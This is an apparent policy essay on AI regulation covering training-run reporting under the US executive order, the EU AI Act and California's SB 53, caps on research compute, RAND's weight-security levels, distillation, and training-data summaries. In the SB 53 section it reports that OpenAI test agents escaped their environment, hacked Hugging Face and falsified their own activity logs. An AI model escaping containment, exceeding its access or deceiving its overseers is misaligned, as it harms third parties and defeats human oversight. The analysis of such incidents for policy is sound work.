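Governments usually learn about a model when its developer releases it. Officials who want to revise a compute threshold or inspect a dangerous model before release need to know about the training run earlier, so some laws require developers to report large runs. These rules work only if a run has a clear start and end, so that there is a date to report, and if the developer can predict the run's size. The reports are also much easier to check while only a few places have enough chips for a frontier run.

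In 2026, several proposals shifted the focus from single training runs to all of a company's chips. They would require the company to report how much of its computing goes into AI research, or would limit that share.

### The American order

Section 4.2(a) of President Biden's 2023 executive order directed the Commerce Department to collect extensive reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). Companies that only intended to train such a model had to report too. The order also required reports on large computing clusters and directed American cloud providers to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models on their chips (Erben et al.).

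In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version, which would have required companies to report every quarter on any covered run or cluster they planned for the next six months, and then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. It was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department never finished it. The quarterly schedule had an advantage over most later rules, because a company would have reported on a calendar date whether or not its training had a clear beginning.

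Pistillo and Villalobos also discuss ways to keep a model's official compute total low, such as model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it. If the original and continued training each took 6 × 10^25 operations, together they would exceed 10^26, but a developer who treated them as separate runs would report neither. California's rule that later modifications count towards the total probably covers this, if the enlarged model counts as a modified version of the old one.

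### Two weeks' notice in Europe

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will meet the threshold. Erben and colleagues tried to work out when a developer knows this. Companies keep their procedures secret, so the dates in the table are estimates for a typical large run.

| Stage | When | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the data centre | 3–12 months before training | The most compute it could use |
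| Designing the model | 1–3 months before | Rough size of the model and its data |
| Small-scale experiments | 2–6 weeks before | A fairly reliable compute estimate |
| Committing the chips | Up to 2 weeks before | The final configuration |
| Start of training | Day 0 | How fast the chips really run |
| End of training | Usually 2–6 months later | The exact total |

They recommend counting the two weeks from the fourth stage, when the developer commits its chips to the run. Elsewhere in the study, they place the point of sufficient certainty one to three weeks before training, or three to four, so the timing is rough even in theory.

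Suppose a developer commits its chips on 1 March and begins a 35-day run on 8 March. It can send the Commission the notice as late as 15 March, a week into training and four weeks before the run ends on 12 April. Officials can use those four weeks to arrange tests, but they have no finished model to test. A provider that wants to contest the presumption of systemic risk also has no finished model to test, so it can do little more than compare its plans with existing models. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a short first notice, a fuller one after training and another when the model is final.

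Officials could check a report by comparing the provider's hardware-based and parameter-based estimates. Erben and colleagues would treat estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. But a dishonest provider could falsify both so that they agree. Independent evidence would have to come from electricity use or cloud companies' records, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. A developer could also divide a run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees the total. Officials have a better chance of finding the computing clusters, because few companies own one that is large enough and satellite images can reveal undeclared sites.

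### Why SB 53 missed the attack on Hugging Face

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, according to the National Law Review. A developer's duties can therefore begin on the first day of a run it expects to exceed 10^26 operations, but it doesn't have to tell the state that the run has begun. Large developers do send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, as described on the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

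Without a notice, outsiders have to guess which models the act covers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited analysts who thought a few models had crossed the threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* put the threshold "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs, which can't be right if Epoch AI's estimates are even roughly correct.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but state officials said the law didn't require OpenAI to report this one.

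An incident must involve a frontier model and be of a kind that the act lists. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), the list includes a catastrophic risk that materialises and a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. A risk is catastrophic if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Nobody reported an injury from the Hugging Face attack.

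The act also lists dangerous deception of the developer. The incident comes closer to fitting this category, because OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own activity logs, according to an outside investigation described by the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The act exempts deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, which arguably wasn't designed to elicit deception, so a stricter official might have demanded a report.

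At a hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He could have meant either condition. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the act isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, which suggests that the attack didn't qualify because of the kind of incident it was. But Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has said that, according to California's own review, the reason was the compute threshold.

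The state published that review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The Governor of California's summary of it, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), doesn't settle the matter, because the review's recommendations would help with both problems. The review recommends expanding incident reporting and having the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. Those standards would make the compute threshold less important. The review also recommends independent testing throughout training, a power to order emergency shutdowns, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement.

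McCandlish may be right that OpenAI's test models took less than 10^26 operations to train, as most of Anthropic's 2026 models did. But even if OpenAI's models had taken ten times that many, the list of incidents would not have covered the attack unless officials had read the deception category broadly, so lowering the compute threshold alone would probably not have produced a report.

Legislators had also made the act harder to correct. To satisfy opponents, they removed the Attorney General's power to adjust its scope by regulation and excluded models below the compute threshold, according to the California Assembly analysis. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the EU's duty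 to report incidents has important limits too, and that similar attacks could go unreported unless regulators interpret the duty in light of its purpose.

### Reporting where the chips go

A company can speed up its progress without a larger training run, for instance by running more experiments or having its models write research code. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to measure this. A company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, what code, data or model it used, and how many GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) it took. The company would then convert these to hours on a standard chip, so an hour on a chip three times as fast would count as three.

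AI classifiers and staff would then sort the jobs. In one example, 64% of the company's compute goes to research that improves its models, 19% to serving customers, and 2% to serving customers in ways that also feed back into training. The remaining 15% covers misuse filters, other research and idle chips. The company would publish figures like these about every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as unrelated to capabilities. An outside auditor would verify them.

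Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under pressure to cheat. A company might run experiments on somebody else's chips, or describe capabilities research as something else. They think stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported a research share of 20% might have a true share of 26%.

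Deciding what counts as capabilities research is harder than adding up the hours. Dean and Larsen include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also makes models safer, and admit that they can't define the category precisely. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want accounting rules that don't discourage companies from reducing risk. A cap based on Dean and Larsen's broad category could discourage them, because a safety technique that also made a model more useful would count against the same cap as a better training method.

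### Caps and waiting periods

Dean and Larsen had already helped to write a proposal for limits, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It suggests that a company use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and 25% for safety work, leaving at most 5% for everything else. To avoid arguments about what counts as safety research, the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%. A company that used that compute to improve its models would then be giving the improvements to its competitors.

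The 70% minimum is easier to evade, because a customer may be another AI company or a start-up doing research on the developer's behalf. An auditor who saw only that an outside account had paid for the compute would count it as serving customers.

A California bill would limit the share of compute that the largest AI developers can devote to recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). State Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor. The developers would publish monthly reports on how much compute goes to safety and how much to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. The Office of Emergency Services would review the cap every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the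 five laboratories moving fastest, but didn't name them or say how the state would measure their speed.

The bill is at an early stage in the legislature. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on AI legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent. On 7 December, lawmakers also announced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

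A cap on the share of chips used for research doesn't limit the total number. Under a 20% cap, a company with a million chips may use 200,000 for research. If it doubles its chips, it may use 400,000, and better methods may let each chip achieve more. Regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage to hold progress at the same pace. Lifland and colleagues propose that the government measure the models' abilities and adjust the limits accordingly, which raises the difficulties of capability testing again.

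Becker's bill would also make companies wait before they use a new model internally to train others. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined federal legislation with a similar wait. A developer would hold back a much stronger model for perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of 14 days, while Lifland and colleagues suggest about nine months. The delay gives testers time to find a model's faults before they can spread to its successor.

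A waiting period doesn't require a company to add up its GPU-hours, but somebody still has to decide which uses of the new model count as AI research. An engineer might ask the model to fix a bug in a billing system and then one in a training program, and the two requests could look much the same in the logs.

### If training never stops

Developers may eventually stop training separate models and instead keep updating one model, partly using what it learns while customers use it. The table shows how this continuous training would affect each rule.

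| Rule | Technical premise | Problem with continuous training | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice | The developer commits to a run of known size | No single date of commitment | Commission guidance on planned updates |
| Commerce's proposed quarterly report | The developer can forecast six months of training | Forecasts become less certain | Corrections in the next report |
| SB 53 coverage from the start of training | The developer can predict the final total | Coverage may begin long after training does | New statute |
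| Compute reports and caps | Research is separate from serving customers | The same job does both | New categories, by statute or regulation |
| Waiting period | A model has a completion date | The wait never starts, or never ends | Apply the wait to saved copies |

Suppose a European provider has trained a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and adds 2 × 10^23 every week, so that the model reaches the threshold of 10^25 after ten weeks. If the provider decides each Monday whether to continue, it could truthfully say that until the last week it didn't know the model would reach the threshold. Erben and colleagues would require notice once a provider commits to a training programme that it projects will cross the threshold within a set period. The Commission could explain this in guidelines without amending the act, though a provider could still delay its notice by avoiding long-term plans.

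If a company trains its model continuously, a cap on research compute will cover either too much or too little. In Dean and Larsen's example, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and 2% to customer service that feeds back into training. If the company learned from every conversation, the other 19% spent on customers would count too, and its research share would rise from 66% to 85% even if it ran no more experiments. A regulator could exempt customer service, but then the company could use it to improve its model without limit.

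An auditor might instead count only the extra arithmetic needed to update the weights, which by the usual rule of thumb is four of every six operations. This would separate training from serving customers on paper, but the company would have to log the two separately. Becker's bill would let the Office of Emergency Services adjust the cap, but changing the percentage wouldn't settle how an auditor should classify a job that serves a customer and trains the model at the same time.

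The waiting period also fails when a model improves gradually. If it improves by 1% a week, no version is much stronger than the one before, but after a year it is about 68% better. If the rule applied to every update, the newest version would always be too recent to use. Regulators could solve both problems by dating saved copies of the weights and letting companies do research only with copies at least 90 days old. But this assumes that everything the model learns goes into its weights. An agent that kept a growing file of notes could keep improving while running on a copy saved a year earlier.

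## Security of model weights

Rules on weight security assume that a model's ability sits in its weights, that a developer can keep the weights file to itself, and that nobody else will soon get a similar model some other way. The first assumption must also hold for a waiting period on saved copies of a model to work.

### Why developers guard one file

Much of the vocabulary of this subject comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024). The study focuses on the weights because they combine everything that makes a model expensive, including compute, data and training methods. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs and can use the model without the developer's monitoring. The thief needs only some chips and the model's architecture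 (the layout of the network), which the weights may reveal. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of just a few can run it. RAND put the cost of running a frontier model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a million tokens would cost under $5.

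Weights are also easier to protect than the other ingredients. An engineer can remember an architecture, and much training data is public anyway. Weights take up a lot of storage, and most people who use a model never need to read the file directly. RAND expected the files, already terabytes in size, to keep growing, which would make a theft easier to notice. For example, if a developer limits outgoing traffic to 10 million bits per second, copying one terabyte takes

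8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^7 bits per second = 8 × 10^5 seconds ≈ 9 days

File size may protect developers less than RAND hoped. According to Barnett, the weights of the top open models were about one terabyte in 2026, so published models, at least, don't exceed RAND's figure. Barnett also cites a 2026 paper arguing that compression makes weight theft easier. If a thief could shrink the file to a tenth of its size, the nine days would become about 22 hours.

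### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about thirty experts and defined five security levels by the attackers that each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers, monitoring of all copies |
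| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Access only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

The experts largely agreed on the first two levels. On the higher levels, some thought SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a developer must cut access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer.

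RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 specification, sets out requirements for that level but doesn't show that any data centre meets them.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 sets no minimum level of security for unreleased weights, according to the text that AGORA reproduces. A large developer that described SL2 measures in its safety framework and carried them out could comply even if its model would interest a foreign intelligence service. The developer may also redact details that would help attackers.

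SB 53 treats the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, so a developer that discovered a theft would not have to report it under that provision until someone was hurt. By then, investigators might be unable to connect the injury to the stolen weights.

The EU AI Act imposes a broader duty: providers of models with systemic risk must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act's explanatory text mentions algorithms, servers and data sets as well as weights. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can sign to help show compliance, requires signatories to plan for insiders and for outside attackers who don't work for a government, a standard roughly equal to RAND's SL3. Signatories must also report a serious breach, including the theft of weights,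 within five days. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anybody can download.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had introduced protections against sophisticated attackers other than governments, but it did not claim it could stop the most capable states. The protections included more than 100 security controls and limits on outgoing data, which rely on the weights' large size. Outsiders can't easily check developers' security claims, but SB 53 gives them some legal force by prohibiting large developers from making materially false claims about following their own frameworks.

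### How long a secret model stays ahead

Keeping a model's weights secret does little to protect the public once anyone can download an equally capable model. Researchers estimate how long this takes by finding when an open-weight model first matches a closed model's earlier results. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of tasks models can complete, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares individual models' scores. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimates the lag in cybersecurity, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), as does Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

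| Source | Date | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Semafor | August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days (177 for the best American model) |

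These estimates understate how long some weights are worth stealing, because a developer can use a model internally before releasing it. If it does so for three months and an open model catches up four months after the release, a thief who took the weights at the start would have a seven-month lead. If nobody steals the weights, software companies could use that time to fix flaws that the model finds, but it would rarely be long enough to develop a vaccine.

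The lag between secret and open models also depends on whether companies keep publishing the weights of their best models. If they stopped, secret models would stay ahead for longer and guarding their weights would matter more. Mozilla reports that policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

The European exemption adjusts to new open models without an amendment. But open models have recently lagged further behind closed ones in cybersecurity than in general ability, so a closed model could lose its protection because an open model is better overall, even though the closed model is still better at hacking. California's duty has no such exemption, so it continues to cover old models that would be of little use to a thief. This is over-inclusive but adds little burden, since a developer can keep old and new weights in the same secure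 system.

### Distillation without theft

A competitor can acquire some of a model's abilities without having its weights, by training on its answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. According to Anthropic, the companies mostly sought skills such as programming, reasoning and using tools, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

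At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, sixteen million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of what Meta used to pretrain Llama 3. The companies still needed a capable model of their own to start from, but a small number of good worked examples can improve such a model a lot in post-training.

American officials consider distillation central to China's progress. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies and said distillation was the core of their development strategy. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, gives a more mixed account. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Reuters also reported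 that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

The weight-security clause in SB 53 doesn't cover distillation, because it concerns the unauthorised modification or transfer of weights. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, according to Reuters, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, targets the practice. Hansen (2026) argues in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that Congress should pass the bill and the government should impose trade sanctions on the companies involved.

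RAND's levels are broader than SB 53's clause. RAND lists distillation as one of 38 ways to steal or imitate a model, and its levels from SL3 upwards include a limit on queries from the same account. But the campaigns Anthropic described averaged only about 670 exchanges per account, so a limit would have to be very low to stop them. Developers can instead look for similar requests across many accounts. The American agencies also suggest subtly changing the answers to suspected distillers, though this would give worse answers to paying customers who were wrongly suspected.

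Outsiders can distil a model only if they can query it. While a developer uses a model only internally, securing the weights blocks the most direct way for others to get its abilities. Once the model is on sale, securing the weights still prevents a thief from getting all of its abilities, but in most countries competitors can legally buy access to some of them.

### Training methods as a secret

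Sam McCandlish of Anthropic credited better algorithms with much of the recent improvement in the company's models. A thief might therefore prefer to steal the methods rather than the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to RAND's earlier study, argues that some methods are worth more than any single model, because a developer can use them in every model it trains afterwards.

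A method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas stolen weights work almost immediately. A criminal group with a few chips would therefore want the weights, while a government or rival laboratory with a large data centre might prefer the methods, especially if its own models were only a few months behind.

Methods are harder to guard than model weights because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between a method's value and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer but simple enough to leak in a casual conversation. Some methods lose their value within weeks, while others give a company an advantage for years.

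They define five security levels for methods, to go with the ones for weights. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice, which many frontier developers may already follow. The fifth bans remote work for researchers and includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. The experts they consulted disagreed about whether such measures are worth the harm to research.

A law that required strong protection for methods would therefore restrict people much more than a law about files does, because it would have to limit what researchers can discuss and perhaps where they can work next. California bars most agreements that prevent employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher there can legally leave with years of general know-how, though not with trade secrets.

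### Stolen weights and the cost of running them

A model that needs a lot of inference compute is less attractive to steal. Ord considers a case where training stays at about GPT-4's level while the inference compute for each task grows 100-fold. Stealing the weights would then save only the cost of training a model like GPT-4, which Ord says was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $6 million to match two years later. Running the stolen model at the scale of a commercial service would cost far more than that in inference. High inference costs also mean that publishing a model's weights would do less to spread its abilities.

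Training has grown since Ord wrote, so stealing the best weights saves more than in this case. The argument also applies mainly to thieves who want to use a model heavily. At RAND's 2024 price, a task that took 100 million tokens would cost about $500. That price would discourage somebody who wanted to run thousands of hacking agents for a year, but not somebody who needed one weapon design.

### Models that keep learning

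Developers can secure today's weights partly because the weights don't change while customers use the model. If a model kept learning after its release, the computers that ran it would also have to update the weights, and the developer would have to secure more systems. If a company gave each of 1,000 business customers its own version that learned from that customer's work, the company would have 1,000 sets of weights to guard. Barnett warns more generally that the sharp distinction between training and inference reflects current methods and may become less clear.

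A stolen copy would also become outdated, because it would lack whatever the original had learned since the theft. The faster the model learns, the more this protects the developer. But if the model had most of its dangerous abilities from the start, even an old copy would be worth stealing.

Some of what a model learns might be stored in notes or databases rather than in its weights. SB 53 defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts, so the definition would probably exclude these records. They would be of little use on their own, but a thief with an old copy of the weights could use them to bring it up to date.

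### Protecting weights or protecting assets

A general duty to protect anything that would give others a model's dangerous abilities can still work after these changes, because the developer can update the list of what it protects. A rule that names weights covers only part of that list. The table compares California's clause with the EU's broader duty.

| What gets out | What the recipient still needs | SB 53's weight clause | EU AI Act's cybersecurity duty |
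|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Chips to run the model | Applies | Applies |
| Answers for distillation | A model to train and the chips to train it | Doesn't apply | Unclear |
| Training methods | Many chips, data and engineers | Doesn't apply | Probably applies |
| Notes from a model that keeps learning | The model itself | Probably doesn't apply | Probably applies |

California could fix its clause by requiring developers to identify and protect any asset that would let someone else reproduce a frontier model's dangerous abilities. That would take a new statute. The state's yearly review may not prompt one, because "model weight" isn't among the definitions that the Department of Technology must reconsider. In the meantime, large developers must review their safety frameworks every year and could voluntarily add training methods to them.

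The drawback of a general duty is that a developer might list too few assets, and officials would need enough expertise to notice. The yearly outside audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could help catch omissions. Mentioning weights as an example would still make sense, since an inspector can ask where the file is and who has access to it.

Export controls such as the rescinded Diffusion Rule have to be more specific. They must name weights or something equally definite, because exporters need to know what requires a licence. Even a perfectly enforced ban on exporting weights would not stop a foreign company from distilling a model through accounts in a permitted country.

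## Records of training data

Training-data rules make a company publish some information, unlike weight-security rules, which keep information inside the company. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires labels on AI-generated content, but these identify a model's output and don't describe its training data.

Records of training data are based on the assumptions that a model's ability comes mostly from material that people made and the developer collected, and that the developer can list this material by source. For some purposes, the list must also help a reader predict what the model is like. These assumptions were reasonable when developers trained models almost entirely on web text.

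### What developers must publish

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of those that exceed 3% of the public data of their type |
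| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and its type (text, images and so on) |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Pages the provider scraped | Crawler names, dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| User data | Which of the provider's products it came from |
| Output of other AI models | Names of the models, if they are on the market |

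A large company that scraped a million domains would have to list 100,000 of them, while a start-up that scraped as many would have to list only 1,000. An illustrator's personal site would probably be too small to appear, so the Commission recommends that providers voluntarily answer questions about unlisted sites. Providers also don't have to list the domains of pages that came in a ready-made collection such as Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. They only have to name the collection.

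California's equivalent, AB 2013, requires developers to provide a "high-level summary" covering twelve topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Developers must also say whether they used synthetic (model-generated) data. The act sets no penalty of its own, but the state could probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law.

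Newer American proposals would require information about individual works. California's AB 412 would require developers to list every registered copyrighted work they use. The bill stalled in 2025 (Mullin, *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, 2025), but legislators were considering it again by June 2026. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that much of the required information doesn't exist. It points out that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works, and that a software company can register code without showing it to the public.

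In Congress, the CLEAR Act of February 2026 would require developers to tell the Copyright Office, before releasing a model, about the copyrighted works they used to train it. The TRAIN Act, another bill, would let a copyright owner obtain a subpoena for a developer's records, but only if the owner has a reason to suspect copying. Developers could answer a question about one novel much more easily than they could list every work they took from the internet.

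### What different readers need

The Commission wrote its form for several groups of readers. Copyright owners and people whose personal data a developer has collected need to know what the developer did. A novelist, for example, wants to know whether the developer copied her book, whether or not the model learned anything from it.

Other readers want to predict what the model will do. A company building a recruitment tool wants to know whether the model has seen enough Polish text to treat Polish applicants fairly. A safety researcher wants to know whether the model could help someone make a virus. The list helps them only if a model's sources are a good guide to its behaviour.

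The purposes in the Commission's notice cover copyright, privacy, discrimination, research and competition, but not catastrophic risk. California's drafters had a broader aim, which LawAI describes as helping the public identify the risks and uses of AI. Bommasani and colleagues also name data acquisition as an area where the public knows too little.

### Whether developers know their own sources

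In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT, audited more than 1,800 text datasets to test whether anyone could write an accurate list. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of licences were missing and error rates exceeded 50%.

In 2024 the group extended the audit to nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the content in widely used datasets came from sources that restricted commercial use. The people who compiled the datasets had often failed to include these restrictions in the licences. A developer could therefore copy a dataset's licence into a training data record in good faith and still mislead the reader.

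Permission to train on a website also depends on when the site was copied. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) examined 14,000 web domains and found that many owners had begun to block AI crawlers. In one year, new restrictions covered about 5% of all the text in C4, a common training set, and 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. A publisher that blocked crawlers in 2023 needs to know whether a developer used a copy of its site made before or after the block.

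### What the disclosures contain

Large developers were slow to publish the required summaries of their training content. The duty applied to new models from August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports finding four summaries by January 2026, along with a similar document from Microsoft, but none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a Tech Policy Press article, suggests that companies were taking advantage of the delay in enforcement.

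Enforcement made a difference. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group to which two of the three researchers belong, keeps a running tally called *GPAI Training Transparency*. It now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that need one but apparently don't have it. Small, open developers such as France's Pleias get the best grades. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta get a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

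These grades measure how well a company filled in the form, which isn't quite the same as how much a reader learns. Blankvoort and colleagues count optional fields as compulsory, so a company can get a low grade without breaking the law. A summary can also get a high grade while giving little information. They gave an A for usefulness to Bria AI's summary for an image model trained only on licensed data, and the form requires very little information about such data.

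The clearest gap is that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled as of August 2026, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most said they used Common Crawl but didn't say which version, so nobody could look up which pages that version contained.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is typical. OpenAI names one public dataset, Common Crawl, and describes the sites it crawled only by type, such as "legal and government resources". It reports using more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the top range on the form, so readers can't tell whether it used 11 trillion or 100 trillion. When asked whether it had licensed data from rights holders, OpenAI added a box marked "other" instead of ticking "yes" or "no".

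Some of the answers are confusing. OpenAI ticked "no" when asked whether it trained the model on users' interactions with that model, but "yes" when asked about interactions with its other products, which it says include ChatGPT. A reader who saw only the first answer could conclude that OpenAI had not used anyone's chats. OpenAI also dates its crawled data from about March 2013, before the company existed, but says in its California disclosure that it began collecting data around 2018. The earlier date may be when somebody else archived the pages.

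The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules and contacted those that had not published the form. Officials will check whether companies have completed the form properly, but not whether they used a particular work, so they could notice a blank field much more easily than a false answer.

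### Data that nobody collected

Developers now generate much of their training data. In the final data mix for Microsoft's phi-4, 40% of the tokens were synthetic, and another 15% came from web pages that a model had rewritten. NVIDIA used more than 98% synthetic data in the alignment stage of Nemotron-4 340B, when it trained the model to follow instructions. Both disclosures date from 2024. Most companies don't publish the synthetic share of their data, and the EU form doesn't require it. In Microsoft's document about phi-4, the section on synthetic and other data scored 9% for transparency.

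OpenAI says it generated training data for GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models, some of them from other companies. It lists reasoning, coding and safety among the subjects this data covers, but doesn't say what share of the training data came from models, either overall or in each subject.

Reinforcement learning fits the form even less well. The synthetic-data section covers training on the outputs of "another AI model", but in reinforcement learning a model mostly learns from its own attempts at tasks. A developer could describe its practice environments under "other sources", and OpenAI uses that section to mention tasks that experienced professionals wrote. But a list of tasks doesn't show what the model learned by attempting them millions of times.

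*Absolute Zero* (2025), by Zhao and colleagues, describes an extreme case in which a pretrained model generated its own programming problems, tried to solve them and was trained on whether the code ran correctly. Its average score on programming and mathematics tests rose by about ten percentage points without any outside examples, so an accurate list of data sources for that stage of training would be empty.

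### What a source list hides

Suppose a start-up trains a model called Student on 5 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and 10 billion tokens of chemistry answers from Teacher, a stronger model on the market. Teacher's developer had licensed a publisher's archive of chemistry journals. Teacher's answers make up a tiny share of Student's training data:

10^10 ÷ (5 × 10^12 + 10^10) ≈ 0.2%

On the EU form, the start-up would select the range of 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, name Common Crawl, tick "yes" for synthetic data, name Teacher and link to Teacher's summary. A reader would learn that the start-up trained Student on Teacher's output, which is useful to Teacher's developer if its terms of service forbid this. But the reader wouldn't learn that Teacher's answers were about chemistry, or that most of Student's skill in chemistry comes from 0.2% of its data.

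The journal publisher could follow the link to Teacher's summary, but would learn only that Teacher's developer had licensed some text. If the start-up had removed every chemistry paper from its web data and said so, a safety researcher would expect Student to be poor at chemistry, and might be badly wrong.

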